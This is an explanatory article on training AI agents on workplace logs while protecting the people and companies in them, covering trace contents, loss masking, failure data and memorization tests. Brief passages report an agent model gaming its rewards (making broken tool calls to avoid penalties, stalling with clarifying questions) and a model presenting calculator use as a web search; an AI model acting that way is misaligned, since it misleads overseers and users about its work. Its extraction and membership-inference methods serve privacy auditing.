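# Training AI on workplace agent logs without exposing the people and companies in them

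## What an agent trace records and whose information it holds

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by operating other software. Besides answering questions as a chatbot does, an agent can search a mailbox, query a database or order a payment, and it reads the result before choosing its next step. Companies use agents in customer service, software development, accounting and office work. The software that runs the agent usually keeps a log of what happened.

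An agent trace is the ordered record of one such task. Developers want to train on traces because they show how a job went in a real company, including where the agent went wrong and what an employee did about it. Traces can also contain passwords, personal details and business secrets, some from people who never used the agent. Whether several companies could train one model on their traces without exposing those people or one another depends first on what the traces contain.

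### From request to correction

Yang, Kou and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Agent Optimization*, describe a trace as a series of steps, each with four entries: the context in front of the agent, its action, an observation and some feedback. A typical log starts with the user's request. The model then produces reasoning, which is text that works out what to do, and makes a tool call, which names a piece of software and gives the values it needs, called arguments. The observation is whatever the software returns, such as an email, a file or an error message. The cycle repeats until the agent finishes or somebody stops it. Feedback, such as a user's correction, often arrives only at the last step.

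OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, part of an open standard for software logs, gives a short example of a trace in which a user asks about the weather in Paris, the model calls a weather tool with the argument "Paris", and the tool returns "rainy, 57°F". Workplace traces are longer. *Soei* (Khan and Kumar K S, 2026) examines 45 coding sessions of one developer at Intel, in which the agent ran tools 20,577 times, about nine times per prompt.

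Now take an invented manufacturer whose agent handles supplier invoices. The table sets out one of its traces, also invented.

| Part of the trace | What happens | Who wrote the text |
|---|---|---|
| Request | An employee in accounts asks the agent to settle a supplier's latest invoice. | The employee |
| Tool call | The agent searches the accounts mailbox for the supplier. | The agent |
| Observation | The supplier's email comes back with two invoices, one for 4,300 euros and one for 3,900 euros that replaces it. Below the text stand a clerk's name and the bank details for the payment. | The supplier's clerk |
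| Tool call | The agent asks the accounting system for the supplier's record. | The agent |
| Observation | The request fails, and the error message prints the agent's access token, a string that works like a password. | The accounting software |
| Reasoning | The agent decides to try again. It also notes that invoices under 5,000 euros skip second approval. | The agent, repeating an internal rule |
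| Tool call | The agent pays the 4,300-euro invoice and copies the bank details into the payment order. | The agent, copying the clerk |
| Correction | The employee points out that the second invoice replaced the first and tells the agent to reclaim 400 euros. | The employee |

This is a failure trace because the agent erred and an employee had to step in. Real products resemble the invented agent. Microsoft's *Payables Agent overview (preview)* describes an invoice agent that picks up email from a monitored mailbox, moves through the accounting program's pages much as a person would, and reads error messages to adjust its entries. It can do less than the invented agent, since it only drafts invoices and leaves the posting to a human, according to Microsoft's *FAQ for Payables Agent*.

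### Credentials, personal data and know-how

The access token is the most urgent exposure because anyone who holds it can act as the agent until somebody revokes it. Khan and Kumar K S found strings that looked like credentials in 1,326 ordinary log records, spread over 16 of the 45 sessions. Their search patterns were broad, and only 208 of those records contained a high-confidence match, with five distinct tokens among them. The logs come from one developer, so they are weak evidence of how common the problem is elsewhere, but they do show that a single secret can end up in many records once an agent has seen it.

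The trace also contains personal data about two people, the employee and the supplier's clerk. The employee used the agent and presumably knew that it kept some record, though perhaps not that the record would show how they gave instructions and handled a mistake. The clerk never used the agent and may not know that it exists. The bank details are the supplier's business information, and they are also personal data if the supplier is a sole trader. Information about outsiders enters traces through the agent's observations, and nobody at the manufacturer chooses what those outsiders write. Microsoft's agent, for instance, imports every email that reaches its mailbox, including those with no invoice attached, so it would also import a job application sent there by mistake.

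An agent that works from screenshots also captures whatever is open on the screen at that moment, which could include a colleague's message or another customer's account. Neither the user nor the agent wrote that material, and it may have nothing to do with the task.

The remaining information is business know-how. The 5,000-euro rule contains no name or password, but a fraudster could learn from it how large an invoice can be before a second person looks at it. The amounts reveal what the manufacturer pays this supplier, and the correction shows how the accounts department treats a replaced invoice. This is a problem for anyone who wants to train on the trace, because an invoice agent would need to learn the approval rule and how to handle replaced invoices.

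### What logging products keep by default

The product determines how much of the invoice trace would reach the manufacturer's logs. OpenAI's *Integrations and observability* describes a kit for building agents in which tracing is on by default and usually covers model calls, tool calls and tool outputs. According to Sentry's *Data Privacy*, the software-monitoring company collects prompts, responses, tool arguments and tool results unless the customer switches this off. Before version 3.0 of its software kit, Sentry classed such content as personal data and left it out by default. Microsoft automatically saves conversation transcripts from agents that customers build in Copilot Studio and keeps them for 30 days unless the customer changes the period.

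Sentry's standard filter replaces international bank account numbers (IBANs), email addresses, bearer tokens (a common kind of access token) and a few other patterns. In the invoice trace, it would probably replace the account number and perhaps the access token, but the clerk's name, the amounts and the approval rule would stay.

Other products, such as OpenTelemetry, leave out message content unless users opt in. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, sends no telemetry to a company's log server until someone sets up the export, and even then Anthropic redacts prompts, tool inputs and tool content in traces unless the company turns them on. Grafana, another monitoring company, has two defaults, according to its *Data handling and privacy*. It stores messages unaltered from agents that customers instrument themselves, but its ready-made integrations for coding agents send only metadata such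 as the model, tool names and timing.

Metadata can still identify people. Exports from Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, include users' email addresses, the paths of connected folders and error messages from the model's API whatever the content setting, according to the company's *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry*. These error messages sometimes repeat part of the request that caused them. The export settings also apply only to the exported copy. Hugging Face's *Agent Traces* explains that Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, save session files on the user's computer. A company may therefore have many traces on its laptops even if its central logs are empty.

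### How a model learns from a trace

Supervised fine-tuning continues the training of a model that can already write, using chosen examples. At each point in a trace, the model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The loss is a penalty that grows as the probability of the actual next token shrinks. The training program adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to reduce the loss. The model therefore learns to imitate the examples, including any mistakes in them. A model trained on the raw invoice trace would learn, among other things, to pay the wrong invoice, so a trainer has to decide which parts of a failure trace are worth imitating.

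In reinforcement learning with checked rewards, the model makes its own attempts and a program scores them. Kakkar, Dhir and colleagues (2026), in *ReToolSQL*, trained a model at the bank JPMorganChase to answer questions by querying databases. The model made 16 attempts at each question, and the score depended mainly on whether the final query returned the right result. Training made attempts that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. When all 16 scored the same, the model learned nothing from that question. Their best model was fine-tuned before reinforcement learning and answered 74.32% of the test questions correctly, against 73.66% with reinforcement learning alone.

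For the invoice agent, the check might be whether the payment matches the supplier's latest invoice. The trace provides the task and, in the employee's correction, the right answer. But new attempts also need a mailbox and an accounting system to act on, and a faithful copy of those would again contain the clerk's email.

Neither method normally trains on every token. Trainers use loss masking: the model reads the whole trace as context, but only some tokens count towards the loss. Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mask the Environment*, give a formula for fine-tuning that covers both the usual practice and the alternative. In simplified notation it is

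loss = −(A + λO) / (a + λo)

where A is the sum of the log-probabilities that the model gave to the tokens the agent wrote, O is the same sum for the observation tokens, and a and o count the tokens of each kind. The usual practice sets λ to zero, which masks the observations. The user's prompt stays masked whatever the value of λ.

The reasons for masking mostly concern learning. A model needs to produce answers, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) warns that computing the loss on prompts wastes effort and can lead the model to memorize them. *What Broke & Why* (2026) adds that an agent doesn't control what a tool returns, so it makes no sense to reward or punish it for that text. Kakkar and colleagues had another reason, closer to privacy. Without the mask, training would have rewarded their model for memorizing the contents of particular databases.

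Masking removes the clerk's email from the text that the model learns to reproduce, but it protects the information only partly. *ACC* (2026) notes that a masked token still influences training indirectly, through the unmasked tokens that follow it. A more direct problem is that agents copy information into their own text, which standard fine-tuning does train on. The invoice agent, for example, copied the bank details into its payment order. In the logs of Khan and Kumar K S, 1,282 of the 1,326 records with credential-like strings were agent messages or tool arguments, so a mask over prompts and observations would have left all 1,282 in the training target.

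Dropping the mask, so that the model also learns to predict observations, may improve performance. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned two small models on 50,000 synthetic traces of command-line work, in which observations made up about 45% of the tokens, and then applied the same reinforcement learning to each. Training on the observations as well raised the smaller model's first-attempt success on a set of 89 command-line tasks from 5.6% to 7.2%. The larger model did slightly worse on a first attempt (11.0% with observations, 12.3% without) but solved more tasks when it had 16 tries (27.0% with, 23.6% without). These gains are modest and mixed, but if they hold up at scale, trainers will have an incentive to make models predict the part of a trace that outsiders are most likely to have written.

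### Who ends up with the model

The manufacturer could train an agent on its own traces and use it only in-house. Outsiders would then have little chance to query the model, but an employee without access to the accounts might still extract information about them from it.

A vendor that sells the invoice agent to many firms could instead pool its customers' traces and give all of them the improved model. The manufacturer's approval rule would then have helped train an agent that its competitors use. Microsoft, by contrast, states that it does not train models on the prompts and responses from its invoice agent. It stores them for 20 days for support and acknowledges that they might include company and personal data. Companies can also train a shared model through federated learning, in which each company keeps its own traces and sends out only model updates or other derived material.

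Publishing a trace exposes it to the most people. Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, accepts raw session files from several coding agents and displays them in a viewer. It warns that these files can include secrets, screenshots, private code and personal data, and advises users to review and redact them first, or to keep them private if in doubt. Once strangers have downloaded a trace, its owner has no practical way to recall it.

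### The argument for pooling

Yang and colleagues make the basic case. Agents in different companies often face similar tasks, so their successes and failures complement one another, yet the traces stay where they are because they are bound up with user data, internal rules and proprietary tools. For pooling to be a sound answer to this, four premises have to hold:

1. Real workplace traces, failure traces included, teach an agent something that other training data does not.
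2. Trainers can remove whatever in the traces could harm a person or a company, or can bound how much of it the trained model gives away.
3. The training value of the traces survives that treatment.
4. Those entitled to permit the reuse can do so, and would.

If made-up invoices with planted mistakes taught an agent just as well, nobody would need the manufacturer's, and the first premise would fail. The second and third premises are in tension, because deleting the approval rule protects the manufacturer but may also delete the lesson, while a trace stripped only of names and tokens still reveals the rule. The manufacturer can consent to the use of its own rule, but it is much less clear that it can consent on behalf of the supplier's clerk. The manufacturer also has to want to take part. Yang and colleagues assume that a rational company joins only if its own agent ends up no worse at its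 own tasks than it would have been alone, even if the average across all participants rises.

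## How much real failure data adds to training

The first premise depends on what models can learn from realistic failure data, meaning traces of work that somebody needed done, including the mistakes, corrections and interruptions along the way. The manufacturer's invoice trace would be an example.

A developer without access to that trace has several substitutes. One is a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule. A researcher could write a task with two competing invoices and record an agent paying the wrong one. The agent would make the mistake itself, but the researcher would have defined the job and what counted as success. Another substitute is a simulated user, a language model that plays the employee and complains about the payment. A third is a synthetic trace, in which a program or a model writes part of the record, for instance by planting an error in a successful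 run and then writing the recovery. A developer can also pay contractors to work with the agent in a mock accounts department. The corrections then come from people, but they have no money or customers at stake.

Real traces might help a developer find failures and, separately, might improve a model that trains on them. Someone who learns from a log that the invoice agent overlooks replaced invoices can write practice tasks about them without adding the log to the training data. The evidence that real traces reveal failures is considerably stronger than the evidence that training needs them.

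### Failures that tests miss

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) describes almost 18,000 sessions with coding agents, collected from more than 700 public software projects on GitHub. The developers had opted in by installing a tool that records their sessions and links them to the code they later saved to the project. 59.4% of the code that agents wrote ended up in the saved versions, and developers deleted most of the rest. In sessions with Claude Code, developers interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns and pushed back in 45.7%, by correcting it, rejecting its work or reporting that something was broken. The 45.7% is not an error rate, because a language model applied the pushback labels and a correction can simply supply information that the developer had left out.

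The interruptions contain information that a benchmark would rarely capture. In 14.7% of interrupted turns, the agent's last step was to finish a plan and prepare to carry it out, a step that makes up only 0.1% of all tool calls. These developers had apparently read the plan and disliked it. A benchmark that gives complete instructions and scores the final code would not record that reaction.

*SWE-chat* probably understates failure, because a developer who gives up and discards the agent's work usually doesn't commit a log either. Baumann and colleagues had a model rate each session's success, and the average was 73.2 out of 100. They calculate that the average would drop to 58.6 if developers had abandoned 20% of all sessions this way and each of those scored zero.

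Richards, Horikawa and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLogs*, reduce this bias by collecting sessions regardless of outcome. Their dataset holds 635,886 sessions from 40,565 popular public repositories that used GitHub's cloud agent service. It includes sessions that ended in an error and sessions whose code the project never accepted. Nobody opted in, since GitHub already displays these logs publicly, but developers might still object to their use in training. Nearly all the sessions come from one agent, GitHub's Copilot. Richards and colleagues describe the logs but do not train a model on them, so they have not yet measured what a model can learn from this data.

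Both collections consist of open-source work. *Trace2Eval* (Shi, Jie and colleagues, 2026) instead sampled 20,000 anonymized traces from the ordinary traffic of an online coding agent. It compared the 14,603 that involved code with SWE-bench, a widely used family of benchmarks in which agents resolve reported issues in existing software projects. Bug fixing made up 13.8% of the real requests and 67.4% of SWE-bench. Every SWE-bench task counted as programming, against 53.1% of the real requests. These shares are rough, because a language model did the labelling and left about half of the real coding traces without a task type, but the gap in bug fixing is large. An agent that practises only on tasks like those in SWE-bench would spend most of its time on bug fixing, which is a small share of what users ask for.

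Shi and colleagues turned 129 of the traces into test tasks, which required reconstructing the user's files. They dropped requests that depended on missing private inputs or on internal platforms they couldn't reproduce. A company's own traces would probably add most on tasks of that kind. The 129 tasks came with a scoring guide, and agents that received feedback based on it improved their work by 10.05 percentage points on average. They made that gain by revising the same work, without any training.

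Surveys suggest that the gap between tests and use also exists outside programming. *How to catch AI privacy violations in data pipelines and agent workflows* (Kota, 2026) reports on surveys by the technology publication VentureBeat. Of the companies that test before release, 42 to 52% had shipped an agent or another language-model feature in the past year that passed its tests and later failed in production. These figures are only indicative, because the June 2026 survey had just 157 respondents, who chose to take part. *Three in four large enterprises have rolled back AI agents* reports on a larger survey, of 2,527 senior decision-makers, by the communications company Sinch. It found that 74% of enterprises had rolled back or shut down a customer-facing agent after launch, most commonly because customer data was exposed. If that is typical, traces of the most serious failures will tend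 to hold some of the most sensitive information.

The best evidence that real records reveal failures comes from a method that uses them for prediction rather than training. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes taking about 1.3 million de-identified conversations with the company's chatbot, removing the last answer from each, and having a newer model answer instead. The company then counted unwanted behaviours in the new answers to predict how often they would occur after release. The typical (median) prediction was off by a factor of 1.5, though the worst errors were roughly ten times larger. For behaviours whose frequency changed a lot between models, this method worked substantially better than the difficult prompts OpenAI normally uses. An automated search of the replayed conversations would also have caught a new kind of misbehaviour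 before release, in which one model used a web-browsing tool as a calculator but presented this to users as a search.

### Learning from failed attempts

Developers often discard failed runs because a model trained to imitate them would also learn their mistakes. Two recent experiments suggest that this is wasteful. Ding (2026) observes in *AgentHER* that a run that failed at one goal is often a correct demonstration of another. A language model identifies what the run did achieve and rewrites the request to match. On a web-task benchmark and a tool-use benchmark, models fine-tuned with the relabelled runs did 7.6 to 11.4% better than models fine-tuned on successes alone. Processing 3,000 runs cost $2.98.

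This method would change the request in the invoice trace to "pay the supplier's first invoice" and keep the agent's steps. A model could then learn from the trace how to find a supplier and enter a payment. It would learn nothing about replaced invoices, because the relabelling discards the employee's correction, the part of the trace that a developer would find hardest to invent.

*What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* (2026) reports that a model with 32 billion weights, trained to work through a computer's command line, learned more from 2,500 failed runs by DeepSeek-V3.2 than from 8,100 successful runs by Claude Opus 4.6. The proposed explanation is that failed runs still demonstrate good habits of looking, acting and checking. A smaller model, with 8 billion weights, struggled to learn from the same failures. The result shows that a failed run can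 hold a good deal of useful material, but it can't establish that failures teach more than successes, because the failed and successful runs came from different models.

In other studies, adding failed runs didn't help. *LEAF* (2026) trained robot controllers on successful and failed runs together, labelled each run with its outcome, and then asked for success at test time. The robots became no better at recovering from trouble. However, the training budget was fixed, so each failed run replaced a successful one, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of adding failures from that of removing successes. *Contextual Experience Replay for Self-Improvement of Language Agents* (2025) tested agents that keep notes on past runs in their prompt, without changing their weights. The agents did better with notes from successes only, possibly because failed runs contained misleading sequences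 of actions.

*The Cost of Failure* (2026) finds that an agent is less likely to finish a task when its own earlier failures remain in its context. As a remedy, it proposes a form of reinforcement learning that gives extra reward to attempts with few invalid tool calls. The reward comes from the software's responses, so the method doesn't need human corrections or anyone else's logs.

The experiments differ mostly in what the developer does with a failure before training. In robotics, at least, relabelling failures helped, but labelling them only by outcome did not. The experiments support keeping failures, but all of the failures came from benchmarks or controlled test environments, so they don't show whether a failure from an accounts department is more useful for training than one from a test suite.

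### Learning from how users respond

Two companies have trained on the reactions of people doing real work. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a code completion system at Tencent Cloud, in which a model suggests the next piece of code as a developer types. The system waited until the developer had moved on, took the code that was now where the model had made its suggestion, trimmed it to a sensible length for a suggestion, and trained the model to produce that text straight away. It did not use the model's rejected suggestion or the edits in between. The invoice agent would similarly learn to pay 3,900 euros on the first attempt.

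Over five months, the share of suggestions that developers accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. A model can raise that figure by making only obvious suggestions, but that explanation is less likely here because the share of all code that came from the model also rose, from 35.2% to 38.3%. The starting model was trained on ordinary human-written data, and the team kept improving its filters and its mix of examples throughout, so the ten-point gain reflects the whole programme and not just the switch to real corrections.

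Dong and colleagues trained the model on data from developers at Tencent Cloud. When they gave it to users outside the company, acceptance rose from 25.01% to 37.55%. This result matters most for pooling because corrections from one organisation helped people elsewhere. But the model only completed single fragments of code and did not carry out tasks. Dong and colleagues also acknowledge that finished code may be a quick fix the developer meant to replace.

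Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, comes closer to training on whole agent sessions. It had already trained its autocomplete model, which handles over 400 million requests a day, on accepted and rejected suggestions, according to Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a similar loop for the company's agent model, Composer. Cursor releases a version of the model, turns users' reactions into rewards, adjusts the weights, checks the result against its tests and releases the next version, sometimes within five hours. A comparison on live users showed small gains, with the agent's edits staying in the code 2.28% more often and users sending 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. The post gives no figure for what the same effort would have achieved with more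 simulated training.

Composer also learned to exploit flaws in its rewards. Cursor at first threw out examples with invalid tool calls, so the model learned to avoid the penalty by making broken calls when it was likely to fail. Later it put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor caught both problems and changed the rewards. A company that received other firms' traces as a finished file would find it harder to catch such problems, because it couldn't watch how users responded to the retrained model.

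Another difficulty for pooling is that Cursor tries to train each version on sessions from that same version or nearly the same one. Its engineers expect older data to make training harder and to increase the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps. Pooled traces would mostly come from other companies' agents, often running on different models. Fine-tuning on corrected outcomes, as Tencent did, depends much less on which agent made the original mistake. An employee's correction may therefore remain useful after the agent is retired, while the record of the agent's own steps becomes less useful.

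### Whether substitutes would do

The case for synthetic data is strongest for software failures. *PALADIN* (2025) takes existing records of tool use, inserts errors from seven standard classes, and has a stronger model write the recoveries, which yields more than 50,000 traces. Timeouts, malformed outputs and similar tool errors probably look much the same in a bank and a factory, so teaching an agent what to do when the accounting system stops responding doesn't require the manufacturer's private log. Most of Composer's training also takes place in simulated coding environments, and Jackson and colleagues write that this has worked very well.

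They found the user harder to simulate than the computer. A simulation has to match what a person would notice, how vaguely they would complain and whether they would blame the wrong thing. Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *UserSWE*, cite studies in which simulated users differed from real developers and in which the choice of persona substantially changed an agent's score. Their own simulated users draw on 20,859 sessions with a commercial coding assistant. In about 53% of the sessions that changed code, the developer began by describing the symptom clearly without suggesting a cause. The team used such counts to calculate how likely a developer is to move from one manner of speaking to another, and the simulated user follows those probabilities.

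They then tested eleven agents on 72 tasks. Claude Fable 5.1 solved the most tasks within one turn (31.9%), but GPT-6-Astra had solved the most by the eighth (81.9%). A single-turn evaluation would therefore have ranked a different agent first. For training, this implies that a model that practises without a user may never learn to use the second and third messages, in which users tell a workplace agent what it got wrong.

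*UserSWE* also suggests a compromise. Its simulated users drew on real sessions only through a set of probability tables, which expose far less than the sessions would. A manufacturer could report how often employees correct a payment, and at which step, without releasing any traces. The tables would not contain the rule about replaced invoices, but a developer could use them to make practice conversations more realistic. Developers can also generate whole synthetic traces from private ones under differential privacy, with some loss of quality.

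Realistic simulation of the software may need private data too. OpenAI wanted to replay 120,000 of its employees' agent sessions with a newer model without touching live systems, so it had a language model simulate the tools' responses. It gave this simulator the original run, the code as it stood at the time, a database of real tool calls with their results, and read-only access to some systems. With this help, simulated runs fooled a model trying to tell them from real ones 49.5% of the time, up from 11.6% without it, where 50% would be pure guessing. Only someone who already had the real traces could achieve this near-perfect simulation.

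Paid contractors working in a mock company would avoid much of this. They bring human impatience and vagueness, and the developer can get their consent in advance and invent the suppliers and bank accounts. But they can't supply a rule that nobody thought to put into the mock company. If its designer had never come across a replaced invoice, no contractor would correct the agent for paying one. A developer could hire experienced accounts clerks to design the exercise, and they would plausibly remember most of the common traps. Real traces would then add mainly rare cases and the habits of particular firms.

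For coding agents, public traces are an even stronger alternative to private ones. Anyone can already download hundreds of thousands of sessions from *AgentLogs*, so a software company's private sessions need to add something new. They might well, since public repositories contain little undocumented legacy code or internal tooling, but nobody has measured how much they add.

None of these experiments settles whether real traces are better for training than their substitutes. A direct test would train two copies of one model with the same budget, one on real failure traces and one on the best synthetic or staged ones, and try both on work from a company that had contributed no traces. For now, the first premise has good support only in a narrow form, which is that people's corrections of real work can improve a coding model, even for users elsewhere. No experiment has yet shown that these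 corrections improve it more than a well-made substitute would. This is plausible for company rules and users' behaviour, but doubtful for ordinary software errors.

### From code to finance, support and medicine

Most of this evidence comes from programming, where anyone can study public projects and a program can often check the result. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) is the closest test of whether public data can stand in for private data of another kind. Sheahan and Carroll repeated OpenAI's replay method with WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations from 2023 and 2024, released with users' consent. WildChat did fairly well for ordinary chat, with an average error that OpenAI puts at a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's own recent data. But for the six failures most closely tied to agents' work, such as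 misreporting what the agent had finished or lying about tools, errors were about 37 times as large as for the other categories.

WildChat is old and consists mostly of short conversations, so newer public agent traces would presumably predict agents' failures better. But hospital records could differ from public code at least as much as agent traces differ from chat. Sheahan and Carroll measured how well public data predicts failures, which might not match how well it trains a model to avoid them.

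Some lessons from public coding traces should carry over to other work. An agent that learns to read an error message before trying again, or to check that a change took effect, can do the same when handling an invoice. The traces can also help developers work out how to turn a correction into a training example in any field.

The content of the corrections is less likely to transfer. A developer can usually run the code and see within minutes that it fails, and the fix ends up in the project's history. The manufacturer might discover the wrong payment only when the supplier's next statement arrives, in a system that the agent's log doesn't cover. A customer who gets bad advice from a support agent may just leave. In medicine, the outcome may take months to appear and have several possible causes, so the trace of a harmful recommendation could look like a success. Method studies on public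 code can't supply this feedback. Before contributing traces to a pool, a hospital or a bank would have to link them to what happened afterwards, which would add more sensitive records to the ones it was trying to protect.

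## How a trained model can reveal what was in its training traces

If a vendor trains a shared invoice agent on the manufacturer's traces, the vendor's other customers never see the traces, but they can question the model and study its answers. The second premise requires that those answers reveal little or nothing about the supplier's clerk.

### What the tests measure

A model memorizes when it retains specific training content, beyond the general patterns in it. A model that finishes "Kind" with "regards" has only learned how people end letters, while one that follows a clerk's name with the right account number has retained something about that clerk. To distinguish the two, most measures check whether the trained model gives the sensitive text a higher probability than a reference does, such as the same model before it trained on the data. *TRAP* (2026) points out that the choice of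 reference therefore determines what counts as memorization.

Extraction means getting a model to output content it memorized. *Retracing the Past* (Ko, Billa and colleagues, 2025) uses a strict definition, under which a passage counts if someone without access to the training data can construct a prompt that makes the model reproduce at least 50 tokens in a row exactly. That works for long passages, but a password is usually much shorter, so a model could reveal every credential in its training data without meeting this definition. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) uses a test better suited to names, which gives the model the 50 tokens that came before a name in the training data and checks whether it continues with that name. This test assumes an attacker who already has part of the document, such as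 a copy with the names blacked out.

Membership inference means telling from a model's behaviour whether a given record was in its training data. The tester already has the record and learns only whether the model was trained on it, but even that can do harm. If a vendor had trained a model only on disputed invoices, a match would reveal that the supplier had been in a dispute. Researchers usually measure how well the test works by its AUROC, the probability that it scores a random training record above a random record from outside the training data. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1.

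A model can pass one of these tests and fail another. Suppose training raises the probability that the model outputs the clerk's account number from one in a billion to one in a million. The model would still almost never output it, so an extraction test would find nothing. But the thousandfold increase would be strong evidence that the record was in the training data.

Extraction tests can also raise false alarms. Szep and colleagues fine-tuned models on private letters from a German hospital. With 32 tries per passage, one model with 8 billion parameters correctly produced 58 different names. Before fine-tuning, the same model produced 101, presumably by guessing common names with some help from the surrounding text. A count of extracted names therefore means little without this comparison.

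### Exposure

Auditors often plant canaries, which are invented secrets, in the training data so that they know exactly what to look for. They then measure how high the trained model ranks the true secret among all the values it could have had. Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking the Secret Code*, define this measure, exposure, as

exposure = log2(N) − log2(r)

where N is the number of possible values and r is the rank of the true value when the model's most probable value comes first.

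For a nine-digit number, N is one billion and log2(N) is about 29.9. A model that had learned nothing about the true number would typically rank it near the middle, at around 500 million, which gives an exposure of 1. If training moves the number up to rank 1,000, exposure is 29.9 − 10.0 = 19.9, and at rank 1 it reaches its maximum of 29.9. Each additional point halves the number of guesses someone working down the ranking would need.

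Exposure can detect signs of memorization long before the model outputs the secret, but it is not a probability. A secret number could rank first among a billion candidates and still have only a tiny chance of appearing in an answer. The maximum exposure also depends on the number of candidates. It is 13.29 for a four-digit code, so a score of 13 is alarming for such a code but much less so for a nine-digit number. A long access token has too many possible values to score them all. Schwarzschild and colleagues ranked their longer codes against 19,999 random alternatives, which caps exposure at 14.29, and reaching that cap shows only that a code outranked those alternatives.

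### Whether loss masking protects observations

The supplier's email can still leak in two ways under the usual loss mask, which in *TrajLong* (2026) also covers system prompts. The email influences the weights indirectly, and the mask doesn't cover any copies of it that the agent wrote.

Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, measured how much text models leak when it is masked (excluded from the training loss). They fine-tuned models on about 5,000 maths or coding questions with answers, then counted how many questions they could recover almost word for word. For one Llama model and the maths data, they recovered 2.31% of the questions without masking and 0.93% with the questions masked, compared with 0.36% before fine-tuning. Masking reduced the leakage in all four combinations of model and dataset, but never to the level before fine-tuning. Some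 of the remaining leakage may come from answers that restate the question.

Schwarzschild and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether a model still memorizes a code when it can copy it from the input during training. They fine-tuned an open model to sort bank customers' messages by topic and planted a four-digit reference code in each canary's answer. In one version, the customer's message also contained the code. In another, the message had a placeholder instead. The researchers then tested both models on messages without the code. When the model had been able to copy the code, median exposure stayed below 1.2, close to chance, even after each code had appeared 64 times. With the placeholder, median exposure reached the maximum by 16 appearances.

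A model that typed codes from screenshots showed the same pattern. Median exposure was 1.39 after 128 appearances when the code was visible, but reached the maximum after four appearances when the code was blacked out.

These results make copying look less dangerous than it did in the logs of Khan and Kumar K S. An invoice agent that copies bank details out of an email mostly learns to copy. The danger is greater when the agent writes a secret with no source for it in view, and ordinary data preparation could create such cases. A filter might remove an access token from an error message but miss it in the agent's next command, which could put that token at greater risk than no filtering at all. Cutting a long trace to fit the model's context could also remove the supplier's email and leave the payment order.

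Agents also alter what they read. In the screenshot task, the researchers had the model type an altered version of the code on the screen. Reversing blocks of characters barely raised exposure, but also shifting each character along the alphabet raised it to as much as 8.76 after four appearances. Most changes an agent makes to an account number, such as removing the spaces, are probably closer to plain copying.

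Training without the mask, as Zhang, Makhija and colleagues did, would be riskier. An email from a supplier usually contains details that the model can't predict from the earlier steps, and the planted codes were memorized fastest when they were unpredictable in this way.

No published experiment appears to have tested any of this on whole agent traces. The screenshot task comes closest, but it has one image and one action, whereas a workplace agent may read a value hundreds of steps before using it. Schwarzschild and colleagues also warn that low exposure does not guarantee privacy, since more determined prompting might recover more than their tests did.

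### Repetition and other causes

When Schwarzschild and colleagues fine-tuned a small model to rewrite emails, codes that appeared eight times had a median exposure of about 4. At 16 appearances, exposure reached the maximum, and the model often output the code exactly. Several passes over the same data should have a similar effect, because each pass repeats every record. *From Representation to Readout* (Dai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that the information about training answers in a model's internal state grew gradually with each pass.

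Earlier studies cited by Schwarzschild and colleagues found that deduplication, which means deleting repeated content before training, reduces memorization. Deleting only identical traces would achieve little, because two traces are rarely identical but the same credential can appear in many of them. The tokens that Khan and Kumar K S identified with high confidence each appeared in about 42 records on average. A trainer would instead have to search for repeated strings across all the traces.

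Repetition alone poorly predicts what a model memorizes from real documents. In the hospital letters, the frequency of a name explained less than 24% of the variation in how often a model with 1 billion weights produced it. Names in the letters' headers were among the most frequent, yet the model memorized them only when the learning rate, the size of each adjustment to the weights, was about ten times higher. Szep and colleagues suspect that the surrounding text and a name's usefulness for the task matter more than repetition.

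Distinctive surrounding text can make even a random string retrievable. *Practical Secrets Extraction Against Black-Box LLMs* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a key next to a provider's name or web address. For names in the hospital letters and in a set of synthetic financial documents, extraction became much more successful as the tester supplied more of the original text, up to about 50 tokens, and improved little after that.

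Schwarzschild and colleagues found that exposure also depends on when a secret appears in training and whether other secrets are repeated in the data, and an audit could easily miss both. With a constant learning rate, secrets that appeared eight times late in training had a median exposure of 13.29, compared with 3.68 for those that appeared eight times early. When the learning rate shrank towards the end, as it often does in practice, the order reversed (1.32 late, 8.76 early). In the screenshot task, median exposure for codes that appeared once rose from 4.11 to 6.99 when the training data also contained other codes that appeared 8 or 16 times. If this holds for real traces, one company's badly kept logs could make another company's secrets easier to recover from a model trained on both.

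Larger models tend to memorize more, though the evidence from fine-tuning is mixed. In the hospital study, larger models produced more correct names under the strictest test even before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning did not consistently increase that number for models with 8 to 12 billion parameters.

In the invoice trace, the access token appears in an error message. If the agent tried five times before giving up, the trace could contain the token five times. The usual mask would exclude all five copies from the loss. Without the mask, the model would have to predict the first copy without having seen the token earlier in the trace, but it could copy the other four, so they should add little to what it memorizes. The same token in five separate traces would be more dangerous, because the model would have to predict it without an earlier copy in each trace. This is an inference from the copying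 experiments. Nobody seems to have measured how retries within a trace affect memorization.

### Fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and distillation

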